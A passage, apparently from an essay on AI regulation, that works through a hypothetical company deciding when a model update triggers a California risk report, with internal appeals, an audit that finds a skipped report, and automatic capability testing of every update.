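| Decision | A rise of 10 percent or more on any dangerous capability test since the last reported version |
| Reason | The law is about risk, and small updates add up |
| Review | In six months, or sooner if the test becomes too easy to measure progress |
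| Published | Two weeks before the fourth update |

The product team objects that a report will delay the fourth update and appeals to the board committee that appointed the interpreter. The stricter reading applies until an outside panel advises the committee. The burden is modest here, because that reading requires the company to write a report, not redesign the model. The company also asks California for guidance, but the state has no procedure for giving it, so the company logs the question and the lack of an answer.

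Six months later, an internal auditor samples updates and finds that one team compared its model with the previous month's version. The auditor tells the board, and the company publishes the missing report. An outside reviewer then argues that 10 percent is too high for biological weapons, where a small improvement could matter more. The interpreter lowers the figure for those tests.

The process could still fail at the start. If the engineer had called the update a routine efficiency fix, as Boeing called MCAS an addition to an existing system, nobody would have asked the question. The company can reduce that risk by running the dangerous capability tests automatically on every update, whatever its developers call it, and sending the scores to the interpreter, the auditor and the product team at the same time.
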